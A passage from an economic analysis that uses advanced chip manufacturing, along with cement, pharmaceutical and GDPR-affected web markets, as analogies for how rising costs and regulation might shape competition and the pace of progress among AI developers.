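Advanced chip manufacturing has gone furthest in the direction some people expect for AI, towards higher costs and fewer companies. Around 2001, more than 20 companies could make chips with the 130-nanometre process, then the most advanced. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now compete at the leading edge. A leading factory cost a few billion dollars in 2001 and about $20 billion by the early 2020s. GlobalFoundries, one of the last to drop out, stopped work on its 7-nanometre process in 2018 because it couldn't justify the cost.

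This increase happened because chips became harder to improve and because the companies that stayed spent more as the market grew, as in Sutton's account of sunk costs that rise with the size of the market. No government caused it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density still doubled about every two years for most of that time.

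Progress has slowed somewhat since the field shrank to three companies. TSMC began large-scale production at 7 nanometres in 2018, at 5 in 2020, at 3 in late 2022 and at 2 in late 2025. The intervals grew from about two years to three, and each step brought a smaller gain in density. Chip features were approaching the size of individual atoms, so it is hard to say whether a larger field would have moved any faster. More companies would certainly have had to split the customers among more factories, and fewer of them could then have paid for the next factory.

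The history of these three companies shows that competitors can keep progress going when the leader stumbles, a benefit that models of racing leave out. Intel led the industry for years, but its 10-nanometre process arrived about three years late. TSMC overtook it, and the best available chips kept improving. If the industry had shrunk to Intel alone before then, the delay would have held back everyone who needed better chips. A second or third AI developer offers similar protection against a failed training run or a mistaken research strategy at the leader, whether or not it makes the leader try harder.

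Companies behind the leader are much further behind in chip making than in AI. The Chinese company SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips by 2022, about four years after TSMC, even though export controls kept it from buying the best equipment. Its progress depended on heavy state support. Japan's government is now funding a newcomer, Rapidus, to attempt the most advanced chips. Where governments consider a technology strategic, the number of firms can depend as much on how much governments are willing to spend as on how many the market can support.

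### Where the cases agree and where they conflict

In all three industries, the imposed costs favoured firms that were already large, but through decisions by different groups. Potential cement makers decided not to build, small drug companies found research less productive, and websites dropped smaller vendors. None of this required a large firm to try to harm its rivals.

They differ on how long the effect lasts. Cement markets still had few newcomers eight years after the law, while most of the web industry recovered within months. The difference seems to depend on how seriously regulators enforced the rule and how hard it was for companies to reverse the decisions they made in response. AI development is closer to cement in how hard decisions are to reverse, since a lab takes years to assemble. In enforcement, the existing AI safety laws are closer to the GDPR in its first year, because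 their penalties are small.

The source of higher costs appears to affect how fast leading firms advance more than the number of surviving firms does. The largest drug companies got less from their research after 1962, although they had fewer competitors and higher sales. Leading chip makers faced a much larger increase in costs and lost nearly all their competitors, yet they kept advancing for years because customers paid for each improvement. A rule that made AI research more expensive without making better models more valuable would put developers in the drug companies' position.

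A firm without rivals has much less reason to innovate in the hard disk study, but innovates slightly more in the processor study. Part of this difference could come from whether customers already own a durable product, but nobody has tested both industries with the same model. The disagreement matters less for a field that shrinks from five developers to three. The hard disk study predicts little change in each firm's effort in that case, and the processor study doesn't cover it because it includes only two firms.

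Only the drug rules were meant to protect people from a dangerous product, and Peltzman deliberately left safety out of his calculation of their costs and benefits. These industries therefore provide a good deal of evidence about who survives a rise in costs, some about how fast the survivors progress, and almost none about whether a company with fewer rivals takes more care.
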